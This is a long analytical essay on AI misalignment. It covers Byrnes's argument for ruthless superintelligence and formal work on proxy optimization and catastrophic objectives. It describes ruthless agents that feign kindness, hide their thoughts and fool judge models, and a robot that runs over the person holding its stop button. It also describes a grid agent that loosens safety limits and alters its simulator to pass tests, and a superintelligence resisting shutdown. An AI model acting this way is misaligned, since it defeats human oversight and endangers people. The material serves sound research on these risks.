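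Even some pessimists have changed their minds a little. Liron used to think that an AI told to make a cup of coffee might go on to optimize the universe, but found that the coding agent Claude Code works for a while, then stops and waits for the next command. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment* reports that its author worries less than five years ago, largely because of the properties of language models, but guesses that only 10 to 20 percent of the necessary work is done.

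AI models do sometimes misbehave. Users complain that models invent quotations and present them as real, and Anthropic has seen models get out of control in its own tests. A model might also behave well only because it is too weak to gain anything by rebelling. Optimists answer that a model too weak to take over should also be too weak to hide the wish to do so, and in late 2025 they knew of no model whose written reasoning contained a real plan for a takeover. This is reasonable evidence about models whose reasoning people can read, but weaker evidence about a superintelligence, especially one trained differently.

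### Consistency doesn't imply a single goal

Omohundro's argument about consistency seems to imply that even a language model with many loosely held values should eventually become an optimizer. This would follow if a capable system removes the conflicts among its preferences, and a system without conflicts acts as if it maximized expected utility.

The trouble is that almost any behavior maximizes some utility function. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made this point in 2018 with the example of a robot that does nothing but twitch. Let h be a complete history of what the robot does, and define:

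U(h) = 1 if the robot twitches at every step  
U(h) = 0 otherwise

The robot maximizes U perfectly and threatens nobody. An assistant that always stops when told to also perfectly maximizes a utility function, one that gives 1 to every history in which it does so and 0 to the rest. The theorems don't show that a system's utility depends on outcomes, such as the number of paperclips, and not on how it acts. We have to assume this to predict that the system will seize resources.

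They also can't show which behavior is wasteful. The traveler who keeps driving from Memphis to Chicago to New York and back wastes fuel only if all they care about is which city they are in. If they enjoy the drive, they are getting what they want.

The philosopher Adam Bales rejects the argument that advanced AI must act as if it maximized expected utility because other agents would otherwise exploit it. An agent can avoid exploitation without ranking all its options. For example, someone might be unable to decide between a job in Oslo and a job in Lima, whether or not the Lima job comes with a small bonus. They might give up Lima with the bonus for Oslo, then Oslo for Lima without the bonus, and end up worse off. They can prevent this by refusing any option that is worse than one they have already turned down, without ever deciding which city they prefer.

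Coherence theorems are therefore compatible with a ruthless optimizer but don't predict one. Anyone who expects one has to explain what would produce it.

### Byrnes's argument for a ruthless superintelligence

Byrnes gives such an explanation in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, which he published in February 2026. He agrees that ruthlessness would be a strange thing to expect of a random object, or even of today's language models. His argument has four steps:

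1. If an AI does something very impressive, such as inventing a new science, there must be an explanation of how it finds the right actions.
2. Only two explanations work in practice, imitation of people and *consequentialist search*, which means finding actions by the results they lead to.
3. Imitation can't go far beyond what people already know.
4. A superintelligence will therefore depend on search, which turns mild aims into ruthless ones unless its designers know how to prevent this.

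He thinks it makes little difference whether language models themselves lead to superintelligence. Developers will reach it either by finding a way to add much more search to these models or, as he expects, by eventually building something else that relies on search from the start.

The first step is hard to dispute, because an AI that chose its actions at random would have almost no chance of building a successful company over many years.

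### Are imitation and search the only options?

Byrnes uses "search" broadly to include both learning from experience, as when someone burns a hand on the stove and doesn't touch it again, and planning, as when someone foresees the burn and puts on oven mitts. He thinks human competence comes from these processes. People also copy each other, but they can't tell directly from hearing a word how to move their mouths to say it, whereas a language model can directly output the next word it predicts.

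Readers of Byrnes's essay suggested other routes to superintelligence. For example, a model could think about a problem for a very long time, and developers could then train it on its best work. Byrnes replies that some of this work would contain mistakes, the next round of training would build on them, and after enough rounds the model would produce nonsense. He says preventing this requires testing which ideas succeed, which he regards as search.

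He also says he would have heard of any other promising approach, because many people would be working on it. This is decent evidence about current methods but weak evidence about a technology nobody has built yet. Developers can also combine the two approaches, as they already do in language models, so whether a system has a single value may depend on the mixture.

### How far can imitation go?

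To explain the limits of imitation, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. People in a similar position invented language, science and industry without training data from the future, using essentially the same brains they had in 30,000 BC. He believes today's language models could not do anything comparable.

One reader objected that a perfect imitator of people would invent things because people do. Byrnes answers that models are better at imitating what people know than how they learn. He says a model given the diaries of a thousand people who spent a month studying category theory, a branch of mathematics, could reproduce the theory and the usual beginners' mistakes. He doubts it could create a field that didn't exist yet.

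Byrnes also thinks reinforcement learning has so far added little to language models' abilities. One study he mentions found that when a model gives a correct answer after this training, the original model could usually find it within about a thousand attempts. Improving the odds from one in a thousand to near certainty takes about 10 bits of selection, because log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10. Pre-training supplies hundreds or thousands of bits, since a model with random settings would practically never produce the answer. Byrnes warns that researchers outside the leading companies may not have studied the best methods.

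AI has since proved and disproved open mathematical conjectures. Even Heylighen, who doubts that AI will become all-powerful, calls the results impressive in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. No model could have copied these proofs from a human author, so they count against Byrnes's expectation that language models would struggle more the further they got from what people had already done.

The discoveries don't refute Byrnes's argument as a whole, because they may owe a great deal to search. Mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well, since a program can check a proof. If search explains the discoveries, step 3 still holds, but search is already a larger part of these systems than Byrnes thought, and step 4 implies that they should be getting more ruthless. If imitation explains them, step 3 is doubtful. Byrnes had said he might be confused if reinforcement learning led a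 model to results that the original model had practically no chance of finding, and the trained model was still not ruthless. To settle this, we would need to know how often the original models could have found the proofs.

Byrnes can still argue that imitation would fail at working alone for centuries and building each new field on the last, which is also different from proving a theorem. But a system might become dangerous long before it could do such work.

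### Does search have to be ruthless?

Byrnes bases step 4 partly on what researchers saw in the 2010s, when many worked with systems that learned by trial and error or planned ahead. In a simple example that Liron credits to Jaan Tallinn, a robot pushes boxes to a finish line while a person holds a remote control with a stop button. A program that searches for the highest-scoring route will find one that runs over the person, because the score improves when nobody can stop the robot.

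Byrnes accepts that people plan and learn from results but mostly aren't ruthless, and this is why he thinks a solution probably exists. He claims that AI will be ruthless by default until somebody works out how to give it something like the brain's Approval Reward.

Several readers thought developers already have a substitute. Developers could start with a language model that has learned human values by imitation, then make it better at search. These readers expected such a system to pursue the results a decent person wants. One reader thought this approach had a more than 50 percent chance of producing well-behaved AI, but was less sure about superintelligence.

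Byrnes replies that the good values would be diluted. A system that keeps making discoveries has to keep changing its internal numbers, and a new field has no human text to imitate. If the system keeps whichever changes lead to success, success will gradually replace imitation as the source of its behavior. If each round of learning replaced a tenth of what shapes its behavior, about half a percent (0.9⁵⁰) of the original influence would be left after 50 rounds.

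The reader suggested continuing to train the system's character. In the same simple model, if a fifth of the new material in every round teaches good character, the share of such material never falls below a fifth. Whether a fifth would be enough is unknown. People also interpret new experiences through their existing values, which can strengthen those values, and an AI might do the same.

Byrnes doubts that the character training would keep working. It relies on a pattern in human writing: people who promise to be honest usually go on to write honestly. If everyone who wrote "I'm going to be honest" then told a lie, training a model to say this would make it lie. The further a system moves from human text, the less reason there is to expect its promises to shape its actions. Developers could instead have a separate, unchanging model judge the system's behavior, but a powerful learner might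 find ways to fool that model.

Another objection is that ruthlessness backfires when others are watching. A person who only pretended to care about their friends would probably slip up and lose them. AI developers can watch far more closely, since they can record everything a model does, repeat a situation with small changes and examine its internal workings. Byrnes answers that a clever enough ruthless agent can imitate kindness and stop once it is no longer useful. He thinks keeping the pretense separate from the truth is easy, just as people can easily discuss both a television character and the actor who plays them. Examining a model's internal workings might expose the pretense, but he warns that developers who trained the model against what they found could teach it to hide its thoughts.

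This answer shows why a reward for good behavior might not distinguish a kind system from one that pretends to be kind. It doesn't show that training will make a system pretend, especially one that started out kind. In *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate*, Byrnes (2026) still expects superintelligence to be ruthless unless somebody makes a breakthrough in alignment. He is much less certain whether more powerful language models trained by today's methods will be badly misaligned.

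## What happens to the things an objective leaves out

Russell wrote that a system searching hard for the highest score on a fixed objective will "often" push the variables its objective leaves out to extreme values, but he didn't work out when this happens. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a mathematical model to work that out. In the NeurIPS reviews of the paper (2020), one reviewer welcomed it as a formal version of Russell's remark.

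In the basic model, the system always finds ways to raise its score and nobody changes its objective, so premises 2 and 5 are assumed to hold. This makes the model a good test of premises 3 and 4, that the objective leaves out things people value and that pursuing the objective competes with those things.

### A website with four attributes

The paper's example is a website that recommends videos or articles. Its designers care about four *attributes*: advertising revenue (A), the quality of users' engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). In the model, each attribute is a number that can't fall below a *lower bound*, and more of any attribute is better if the others stay the same.

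Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the site can't have as much as it likes of everything. A *resource constraint* says which combinations are possible:

A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

The *true utility* of a state is how good it is when every attribute counts, which in this example is A + B + C + D. The *proxy* depends on only some of the attributes. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers tell the system to maximize revenue and engagement quality.

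The best possible state has all four attributes at 5, for a total of 20. Suppose the site starts with A and B at 2 and C and D at 6, for a total of 16, and that no attribute can fall below 0. The starting state uses only 80 of the 100 units available, so the system can raise revenue and engagement for a while without lowering diversity or well-being. When the spare units run out, it has to lower them to go further. At first this still raises the total, which can reach 20. But the system continues past that point because its score is still rising. It ends with A and B at 7.07 and C and D at 0, for a total of 14.14.

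When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ran their version of the example, the total rose, leveled off and then fell below its starting value, whichever two attributes the proxy included. Someone who watched only the early results would have concluded that the proxy was working.

The loss also depends on how much the designers leave out. With the same constraint and a starting total of 16, a system that maximizes only one of the four attributes ends with a total of 10. A system that maximizes three of them ends with 17.3, which is better than the starting total, although the fourth attribute falls to zero.

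### Why omitted attributes fall to their minimum

The paper's first theorem is that if the system settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there. Suppose the website has settled into a final state with content diversity still above its minimum. The system could reduce diversity slightly without lowering its score, because the proxy doesn't depend on diversity. This would free some of the users' attention, which the system could use to raise revenue and therefore its score. So the system had not reached its highest score and would not have stopped there. The same proof applies to every other omitted attribute.

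The proof doesn't depend on which algorithm the system uses or what route it takes, but it assumes that the system reaches its highest possible score, that raising a counted attribute always raises the score, and that raising any attribute always uses up resources. It also assumes that the system can make small trades, giving up a little of one attribute for a little of another.

Omissions can do less harm when choices come in whole units. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, describes a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who cares about all three equally. If the objective counts only the attic and the bedroom, the robot never prefers a plan that cleans fewer rooms, so leaving out the kitchen can't mislead it. If the objective counts only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning both other rooms, though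 its owner would consider that worse. As a rule of thumb, an omission is harmless if everything omitted matters less, combined, than any single thing the objective includes. The rule fails if the robot can clean part of a room, because the objective that counts two rooms would then rank cleaning a tenth of the attic above cleaning the whole kitchen.

### Happiness without beauty

The philosopher Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, uses an example small enough to work out by hand. Suppose people value happiness, x, and beauty, y, equally, so that true utility is x + y. Neither can fall below 0, and the resource constraint is:

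2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Each further unit of happiness or beauty costs twice as much as the one before. The best state divides the resources equally, with x and y both at log₂ 10, or about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. But beauty is hard to measure, so a system maximizes happiness alone. If the world starts with 3 units of each, the system might take it through these states:

| Happiness | Beauty | Total | What has happened |
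|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 | Starting point, with some resources unused |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 | The system has put the unused resources into happiness |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 | It has begun to give up beauty |
| 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 | It has given up another unit |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 | No beauty is left to give up |

The trades get steadily worse. Giving up the first unit of beauty yields 0.42 units of happiness, and giving up the last yields only 0.08. In the final state, a small amount of resources would add 19 times as much to true utility if the system spent it on beauty instead of happiness. Like the doctor who lies to forty patients to lower the average pain score by 0.01, the system gives up any amount of beauty for any gain in happiness.

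If the world starts with only 2 units of each, the system ends in the same place, but the total rises from 4 to 4.25, so people are slightly better off even though they have lost all beauty. The theorem proves only that the omitted things will fall to their minimum. Whether people end up worse off depends on where they started and how much those things mattered.

### Why past correlation is weak protection

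People usually choose a proxy because it has risen and fallen with what they want. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) points out that this correlation doesn't show that the policy with the best proxy score is also the best policy. The paper adds that some proxies stay useful under optimization pressure, depending on the measure, the choices available and the environment.

Neth observes that the first theorem explains one way a correlation can break down, because its proof holds even if the thing in the proxy has no value. Suppose a city cares only about how much its pupils learn, but rewards schools only for test scores. While nobody is trying to raise the scores, pupils who learn more also score higher. But if drilling pupils on old test questions raises scores faster than teaching does, and both use the same school hours, a school that maximizes scores will replace teaching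 with drills, which breaks the correlation that held while no school made that trade.

Random measurement errors are often less harmful than omissions. *Constructing Goodhart*, an essay on LessWrong, explains that if a proxy equals the true value plus unrelated noise of roughly constant size, maximizing the proxy is still the best available choice. According to the essay, the danger comes from valuable things that the proxy leaves out and that the same decisions affect. A proxy can also include every attribute and still be slightly wrong about some of them. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) includes this case in its models.

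### When the loss has no limit

The second theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* concerns how bad the result can be. Suppose beauty in Neth's example could be negative, so that a city could be hideous as well as plain. If the lower bound on beauty were −10, the system would give up ten more units of beauty to raise happiness by 0.07, from 4.25 to 4.32. The total would fall from 4.25 to −5.68. If the lower bound were lower still, the total would fall further, although happiness would never reach 4.33.

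Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can happen with every proxy that omits something if, and only if, a condition called *compactness* holds. For any level of true utility, the set of states that are at least that good and possible with the available resources, ignoring the lower bounds, must include its own edges and not extend to infinity. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.

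We can see why compactness leads to unlimited harm by choosing a level of true utility that we would consider a disaster, such as −1,000. The feasible states at least that good form a compact set, so one of them has the highest proxy score. Reducing an omitted attribute slightly in that state frees resources for something the proxy counts. If the lower bound allows this reduction, the new state has an even higher proxy score. It must be worse than −1,000, because no state in the original set scores higher than the one we started from. A system that keeps raising its score will eventually push true utility below −1,000.

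Diminishing returns are a common reason compactness holds. A town's fiftieth hospital adds much less to people's lives than its first, but its land and staff may cost more. If the benefit per unit of cost keeps falling toward zero for every attribute, then under some further technical assumptions, trades that begin well eventually become terrible.

### Neth's objections to the condition

Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain when maximizing a proxy does harm.

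Compactness is too weak a condition because the theorem guarantees harm only if an omitted attribute can fall low enough. In the happiness and beauty example, a world that starts with 2 units of each ends up better off if beauty can't fall below 0. If the lower bound were −1, the system would end with 4.29 units of happiness and −1 of beauty, and the total would fall from 4 to 3.29. Compactness doesn't depend on the lower bounds, so it holds in both cases.

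It is too strong because it rules out any true utility that has a worst possible value. Suppose nothing can be worse than 0. Then every affordable state is worth at least 0, and if we ignore the lower bounds, those states stretch away forever toward less and less of everything. Compactness fails, but maximizing a proxy can still do harm. Neth shows this by squeezing the totals in his example into the range from 0 to 1 with a formula that preserves their order:

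u = 1 / (1 + e^−(x + y))

The starting point with 3 units of each is now worth 0.998, and the state without beauty is worth 0.986. Maximizing happiness still makes things worse, although the theorem no longer applies. Neth adds that some philosophers have independent reasons to want utility to have limits, since unlimited utilities cause problems for decisions under uncertainty.

The lower bounds also affect what the theorem implies about people. If a one-value optimizer lowers happiness only to free resources, it would probably stop at zero, with no people left, because a miserable person still needs food and space. The theorem could be taken to imply unlimited misery, since happiness is an omitted attribute and misery is far below zero. That reading relies on the model's assumption that less of an attribute always takes fewer resources, which stops being true once tormenting a person would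 take more resources than removing them.

An attribute that an objective leaves out can fall to its minimum without anything going wrong. Suppose a charity has $5 million for two programs, and each dollar does twice as much good in the second. If the charity maximizes spending on the second program alone, the first gets nothing, which is also the best use of the money. But if it maximized spending on the first program instead, it would do half as much good as it could.

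### Two conditions about balance

Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if every state that is best by true utility contains more than the minimum of at least one omitted attribute. A proxy maximizer then can't reach a best state, because it drives all the omitted attributes to their minimum. The happiness and beauty example satisfies Minimal Balance, because the best state has 3.32 units of beauty. The example of the charity that funds only its better program doesn't, because the best state gives the other program nothing.

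Neth defends Minimal Balance by comparing the attributes to people bargaining over a fixed sum of money. If only some of them attend, they may divide all of it among themselves, but a fair agreement would be unlikely to leave every absent person with nothing.

Minimal Balance implies only that the result will fall short of the best, which people rarely achieve anyway. Neth therefore adds a more demanding condition, *Actual Balance*. It holds if the present world has more than the minimum of some omitted attribute and is better than every possible state with that minimum. Maximizing the proxy will then eventually leave people worse off than if they had done nothing.

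Both starting points in the happiness and beauty example satisfy Minimal Balance, but only one satisfies Actual Balance, a difference that compactness does not capture. The best possible world without beauty has a total of 4.25. This is worse than starting with 3 units of each, so Actual Balance holds in that case, but better than starting with 2 units of each, where it fails.

Neth's example is a university department that maximizes the number of papers it publishes. The department may benefit from accepting slightly less significant papers if it can publish many more of them. But Actual Balance holds if its current work has some significance and no number of papers with no significance could make up for losing all of it. The department will then eventually publish many variations on one paper and achieve less than before.

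These conditions also require less precision about values. One NeurIPS reviewer doubted that a fixed list of numbers leading to a single score could capture what people want. Minimal Balance requires us to know only which states would be best. Actual Balance requires a ranking of states from better to worse, possibly with gaps, but no measure of how much better one state is than another.

For the same reason, neither condition determines how large the loss will be. In the version of Neth's example where utility is bounded between 0 and 1, Actual Balance holds, but the loss is only about 1 percent. The condition is enough to predict harm, but predicting catastrophe requires a further argument about the size of the loss.

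Actual Balance also comes close to assuming its conclusion. If nothing could compensate us for losing some attribute, and the system will remove it, the result follows immediately. We still have to judge which attributes are impossible to compensate for. This is easy for a paperclip maximizer, because its objective omits health, freedom, friendship and the existence of people, and no quantity of paperclips would make up for losing any of them. But Actual Balance is probably false for an objective that omits only public fountains.

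### Does greater ability make the loss worse?

A more capable system gets closer to the highest possible score, so it comes closer to removing everything its objective omits. But it can also invent ways to produce more with the same resources, which relaxes the resource constraint. Suppose new technology raised the limit in Neth's example from 20 to 1,000. A system maximizing only happiness would produce 9.96 units of it and no beauty. That total is well above the starting total of 6, so Actual Balance would no longer hold, and the system would have improved the world by its inhabitants' own standards.

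This depends on adding happiness and beauty together. If true utility were instead x × y, the starting point would be worth 9 and any world without beauty would be worth 0, no matter how much technology improved. The effect of greater ability therefore depends on whether a large amount of one good can make up for the complete loss of another. The sum and the product in the earlier discussion of value fragility differ in the same way. A system with one real human value might produce enough of it to compensate people for some losses, but a paperclip maximizer could not, because people have little use for extra paperclips.

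Neth suggests two ways to measure the loss from using a proxy. *Ideal proxy loss* is the utility of the best possible state minus the utility of the state the proxy leads to. In the original example it is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.40, so people should be willing to give up 2 units of utility to discover and maximize true utility. *Actual proxy loss* is the utility of the starting state minus the utility of the final state. It is 1.75 for the world that starts with 3 units of each, and −0.25, meaning a gain, for the world that starts with 2.

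The theorems cover where optimization ends but not how fast it gets there. Neth doesn't estimate how long a proxy remains useful, because that depends on the route the system takes. A weak system might improve people's lives for decades before it began making the harmful trades, while a superintelligence might reach them quickly.

### Do the things people value always compete?

Premise 4 enters the model as the assumption that increasing any attribute always uses more resources. Another NeurIPS reviewer thought such assumptions were "doing a lot of work", and restated the first theorem roughly this way. If moving in some direction always allows more utility to be gained elsewhere, an optimal agent will move that way as far as it can.

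The LessWrong user vojtakovarik considers the model's assumption about resources unrealistic. Suppose two neighbors spend a month plotting against each other and then burn down each other's houses. If they gave up their plans, both would have better houses and save time and effort. The model can't represent this, because in it two better houses must take more resources than two worse ones. In the real world, a system with different goals from ours could often gain by helping us stop wasting resources.

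The model allows some gains in one value without losses in another. In Neth's example, the system raises happiness from 3 to 3.58 before reducing beauty, because some resources are unused. The model excludes any change that improves everything and also saves resources.

One reader replied to vojtakovarik that costs do rise in most cases that matter, because almost any goal benefits from more computation, and computation takes energy. The reader agreed that these costs may rise so slowly that everyone can still gain for a long time.

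*Constructing Goodhart* analyzes an old story about Soviet factories that shows how such gains run out and the same instruction starts to do harm. The planners judged a factory by the number of nails it made, so it produced huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. Suppose the factory has a ton of steel and starts by making 2,000 half-kilogram spikes that nobody wants. Switching to ten-gram nails raises the count to 100,000, and the nails are also more useful. Switching to half-gram nails raises it to two million, but none of them will hold a board.

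The harm also depends on which decisions the proxy guides. If the factory uses the number of nails only to decide how many machines to buy, the proxy does no harm, because another machine doesn't change the size or strength of a nail. The proxy does harm when the factory also uses it to choose the mold, which can change both.

According to the essay, most organizations have probably made nearly all the improvements that have no drawbacks, since people readily agree to them. This is plausible for a single factory but less so for the whole world, where wars and avoidable diseases persist. vojtakovarik makes a similar judgment, granting that every gain will harm someone once all resources are used perfectly but thinking we are very far from that point.

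An attribute that the objective leaves out can also be spared for as long as the objective depends on it. If a paperclip maximizer still relies on human mechanics, it can't free any resources by letting them get too sick to work, so the proof doesn't apply to the level of health their work requires. It does apply to any health beyond that level, and to all of their health once robots do the repairs.

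Premise 4 is therefore often false at first and more likely to be true later. An optimizer with unlimited use for resources has a reason to keep going after the mutual gains run out, and each further gain then reduces something its objective leaves out. If it were strong enough, it might do this sooner, taking the neighbors' land instead of negotiating peace between them if that yielded more paperclips.

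### Stopping in time

People often have no alternative to proxies because true utility is usually too complicated to write down, so Neth doesn't conclude that they should stop using them. He also rejects the suggestion that consistent preferences would make a system safe, since consistency puts no limits on the system's goals.

His most practical suggestion, which he calls "chill optimization", is to build the best proxy available, optimize it, and stop as soon as life starts getting worse. People can then look for a better proxy and try again. They only need to know whether true utility is rising or falling, not its exact value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study people who update the proxy over time.

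In the example that starts with 3 units of happiness and beauty, the total rises to 6.58 while the system uses up the spare resources, then falls as soon as it begins to give up beauty. Someone who stopped the system at the peak would keep almost all of the possible 6.64. If they noticed only after two units of beauty were gone, the total would be 5.17, lower than at the start.

It is often hard to know whether things are getting worse. The effects of a decision may appear years later, and the omitted attributes are often ones nobody can measure. Even if people notice a decline, a natural disaster or a hostile group might have caused it while the system was helping. People might also stop the system too early. If the proxy is poor, they might never benefit, because the system can do harm from the first step.

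Another approach is to forbid the system to change anything its proxy omits. In the same example, a system that had to keep beauty at 3 would also stop at 6.58. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under this restriction a suitable proxy never rises without true utility rising too, but they acknowledge that it would be hard for people to protect a large and unknown set of attributes. A NeurIPS reviewer added that the world changes by itself. If the proxy omits the height of a growing tree in the garden, a robot that has to keep that height constant will keep cutting the tree.

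Stopping in time also requires a system that lets people switch it off, so this approach works only if premise 5 is false. A city council can drop a bad target for its schools, although laws and habits may slow it down. A superintelligent optimizer would have a reason to prevent people from dropping its target. Neth still thinks it is arguably easier to make AI systems accept being switched off than to construct the best proxy for every situation.

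## How accurate an objective must be as the optimizer gets stronger

An objective can include everything people care about and still be wrong about some of it. It might assign the wrong value to one rare situation, or weigh all the good things in the wrong proportions. A weak system can often do useful work with such an objective, but two mathematical papers from 2026 argue that the same objective can become disastrous when a much stronger system pursues it. Both papers examine how accurate the objective must be, assuming that the system does whatever best serves its objective (premise 2) and that nobody stops it (premise 5).

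### A railway junction

Cross and colleagues imagine researchers who train an agent, check that its values are close enough to human values, and then let it change the world. The utility function f represents what people value, and g what the agent values. Their optimizer starts with a probability for each state and shifts those probabilities. With no power, it leaves them unchanged. As its power grows without bound, the expected value of g never falls and approaches the highest value g can take.

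The Boltzmann optimizer is a simple example. If state x starts with probability p(x), its probability at power k is proportional to:

p(x) × e^(k × g(x))

Suppose an agent controls two switches at a junction that two trains are approaching. People give a value of 0.9 to letting both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 to making one of them turn, which slows it down, and 0 to making both turn, which causes a crash. The agent agrees about the first three settings but gives the crash 1.0. If all four settings start out equally likely, more power has these effects:

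| Power | Chance of a crash | Agent's expected score | Expected human value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 99.3% | 0.999 | 0.006 |

People lose almost nothing from the mistake at power 1 and almost everything at power 50. Power isn't harmful in itself, since the same optimizer with the correct values would reach 0.87 at power 10 and 0.90 at power 50.

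Cross and colleagues call an objective g *catastrophic* if every optimizer that pursues it, from every starting point, drives expected human value to its lowest possible level as power grows without limit. They call it *η-catastrophic* if human value always ends up at or below some level η. Under these strict definitions, an objective that leads some optimizers to disaster and others to a good result isn't catastrophic, so excluding all the catastrophic objectives would not make the rest safe.

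### How many mistakes are too many?

In their simplest model, the world has a finite number of states, and the researchers can limit the share of states on which the agent and people disagree. If people give no state a perfect value of 1, a single mistake can cause a catastrophe. This happens when the agent gives a 1 to the worst state, as it does at the junction.

One mistake among four settings is an error rate of 25 percent, which seems easy to detect. But 20 switches have 1,048,576 possible settings, so one mistake among them is an error rate of less than one in a million.

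People who would be happy with many different outcomes are better protected. A catastrophic objective has to be wrong about every perfect setting as well as the worst one, because otherwise an optimizer might choose a perfect setting. If people considered 10,000 of the million settings perfect and gave the others at least two different values, a catastrophic objective would have to contain 10,001 mistakes.

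Another model by Cross and colleagues describes the world with continuous quantities, such as the positions of atoms in a box. They prove that some catastrophic objective will pass the test however rare large disagreements between f and g are, unless they are eliminated entirely. To construct one, they copy the human values, lower the highest ones slightly, and add a thin spike that gives the worst state a value of 1.

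If the spike covers a billionth of all possible states, a million random tests have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting it. But a strong optimizer searches for the highest score, which is at the tip of the spike.

If the researchers could guarantee that the agent's values never differed from human values by more than 0.05 in any state, the state it rated highest would be at most 0.1 worse for people than the best one, however powerful the agent became. The safety of a very strong optimizer therefore depends on the size of its largest error, but random testing mostly measures how common errors are.

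Cross and colleagues stress that they prove catastrophic objectives exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. They don't consider the spike particularly natural, and they expect the most natural objectives that pass a strict test to be well aligned. To estimate the risk, they would need to know how likely training is to produce each possible objective. They considered assuming that simpler objectives are more likely, but an objective's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, so a suitable choice of language can make the probability of any given objective as high or as low as we like.

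It would be a strange coincidence if an objective gave a mistakenly high score to exactly the worst state of the world, but a lesser disaster requires less coincidence. If most unfamiliar states would be nearly worthless to people, a mistakenly high score for almost any of them could lead a strong optimizer to one that is nearly worthless. The theorem doesn't establish whether training tends to produce such mistakes.

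### The right values in the wrong proportions

A list of values can be dangerous even if it omits nothing. Cross and colleagues also consider an agent that cares about everything people care about and always prefers more of each thing, but may trade one for another at different rates than people would. They look at the states in which nothing on the list can improve unless something else gets worse. If people would consider any of those states bad, some objective that meets these requirements will lead a strong optimizer to that state.

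Their example is an agent that buys ingredients and cooks for a restaurant. It cares about the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction. It might still spend the whole budget on as many terrible meals as possible, although it would prefer the customers to be happy if that cost nothing.

Such an objective leads to the very worst state only if the possible states form an unusual shape, so a complete catastrophe is less likely here than in the continuous model. But the theorem puts no limit on how wrong the proportions may be. Neth's example of happiness and beauty, in which people value the two equally, can show how much this matters. Suppose a system with unlimited power gives each unit of happiness a weight of 1 and each unit of beauty one of these weights:

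| Weight on beauty | Happiness | Beauty | Total value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 0.5 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 0.1 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| 0.05 | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

People lose less than 3 percent of the possible value if the objective gives beauty half its proper weight, but giving it a twentieth of its proper weight has the same result as leaving it out.

In other worlds, an inaccurate objective does more harm. Suppose each of ten units of resources can produce one unit of happiness or one of beauty, and the value to people is happiness multiplied by beauty. The best choice is five of each, worth 25. A system that maximizes 1.01 × happiness + beauty will spend all ten units on happiness, so the result is worth 0.

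### Why a random agent is safer than a capable one with the wrong goal

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies how much designers would have to tell a very capable agent about what they want. A *consequentialist objective* scores outcomes and ignores how the agent brings them about. Rewarding an AI for curing cancer is consequentialist, while training it to copy doctors is not. The advantage of a consequentialist objective is that people can ask for a cure without knowing how to find one, but it also leaves the agent free to use methods they would never have allowed.

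Marklund and colleagues compare two agents that know nothing about what people want. One acts at random, such as a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which will probably fall over and stay there. The other is superintelligent but has a random objective, perhaps an untrained network that scores each image from its camera. This robot would use everything it knows to produce the highest-scoring images, and the world might look nothing like ours by the time it finished. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set somewhere between the results of these two agents.

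They also describe an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If it made random changes, it would have trouble getting any accepted, so it would probably do little damage. Suppose instead that it is very capable, and its objective is to reduce the number of outages and pass simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that begin when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, then changes the simulator so that the software still passes. The number of outages falls, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises.

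Engineers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them. Marklund and colleagues accept that people can usually correct any particular flaw in an objective, but think there are too many possible flaws to find and exclude in advance.

### How much information would a safe objective need?

Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information about human preferences that a safe objective has to contain:

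bits ≥ (1/a) × D(t, b)

Here t is the safety threshold. The baseline b is how well a capable agent does with a random objective, plus half the standard deviation of that result. The *attainability* a is the chance that a capable agent could bring about one specific outcome if it tried, taking the outcome for which this chance is highest. D measures how far t is from b:

D(t, b) = t × log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) × log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b))

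If t is 0.5 and b is 0.01, D is about 2.33 bits. If attainability is one in a million, a safe objective needs at least 2.33 million bits.

A simplified version of the proof shows why the two parts multiply. It sorts all outcomes into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The designers have to fix the objective before anyone knows which group that is, so it must rank a safe outcome first in every group. A random choice would be safe 1 percent of the time. Raising this to 50 percent takes at least 2.33 bits per group, or 2.33 million bits in total.

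The minimum of 2.3 million bits is about 290 kilobytes, less than many photographs. At Shannon's estimate of one bit per letter, it is roughly the information in four novels. If attainability were one in a trillion, a safe objective would need as much information as four million novels. The baseline b has a much weaker effect, since reducing it from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the minimum only to 5.6 million bits.

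Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be too demanding to meet in practice. In their model of the grid, an outcome is the complete history of everything the agent will observe, and describing one might take terabytes of data. Any particular history is also very unlikely to be attainable, so the objective might have to cover millions or billions of alternative histories.

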